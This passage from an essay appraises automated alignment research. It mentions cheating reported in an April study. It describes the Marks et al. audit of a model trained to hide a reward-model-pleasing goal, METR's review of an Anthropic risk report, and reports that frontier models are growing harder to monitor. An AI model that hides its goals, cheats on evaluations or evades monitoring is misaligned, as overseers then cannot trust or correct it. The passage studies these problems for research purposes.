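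A reader replied under the post that all research involves small judgments, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Human science corrects errors in these judgments because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the work, they may all make the same mistake, with no independent group to catch it, and replication by the same model wouldn't help much. The objection also applies to the August study, in which one model did the research and reviewed it.

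Hubinger was more pessimistic than Leike. Posting as evhub (2025), he called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* but remained very worried about future ones. According to Stanciuc, he wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Leike could reply that finding the plan is the automated researcher's job. Their disagreement is still telling because both are senior people at the company most committed to the approach.

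### Finding out whether a model is aligned

The checks on trained models, the program's weaker part in mid-2024, have improved since. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an experiment much like the stress tests in the 2023 plan. They trained a model to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, and to hide this goal. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model, and three of them found it. Some used sparse autoencoders, the interpretability tool that the Superalignment team had applied to GPT-4.

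The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal activity or training data, failed to find the planted goal. The experiment shows that people can find such a goal if they have enough access and know to look for one. It doesn't address thezvi's objection that people can only plant kinds of misalignment they have already imagined.

Checks on real models are less reassuring. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the risk could rise as models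 become more capable.

More capable models may also be harder to check. In September, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misaligned behavior. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models generally were becoming harder to monitor.

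### Continuing the work and confirming it

A leading AI company was still funding the approach more than two years after the team closed, so the field had not abandoned it. The funding is much weaker evidence that the approach is sound, because Leike was so confident in the plan in 2023 that he would probably have continued the research somewhere even if the approach was unsound.

Anthropic's support is slightly stronger evidence, because the company could have used its chips and staff for other work. But it presumably hired Leike partly because it already liked his program. Two former members of OpenAI's team also worked on the April study, which addressed a problem that the team had made popular and used the team's own measure of success. The researchers openly reported the failed production trial and the cheating, and they released their code and data, but researchers who continue their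 own program aren't independent judges of it.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He also expected many methods to start failing once models far exceed human ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was still unconvinced, writing in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic looks great if its approaches can solve the problems, but that otherwise things look "rather grim for everyone".

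In 2023, OpenAI defined success as producing evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community, and by late 2026 that community was not convinced. A group with no former Superalignment members could now use the published code to look for a better training method, try it on a large commercial model and check the result with tests that neither the agents nor the developers had seen. A clear improvement on that model would be stronger evidence than another high score on small models.
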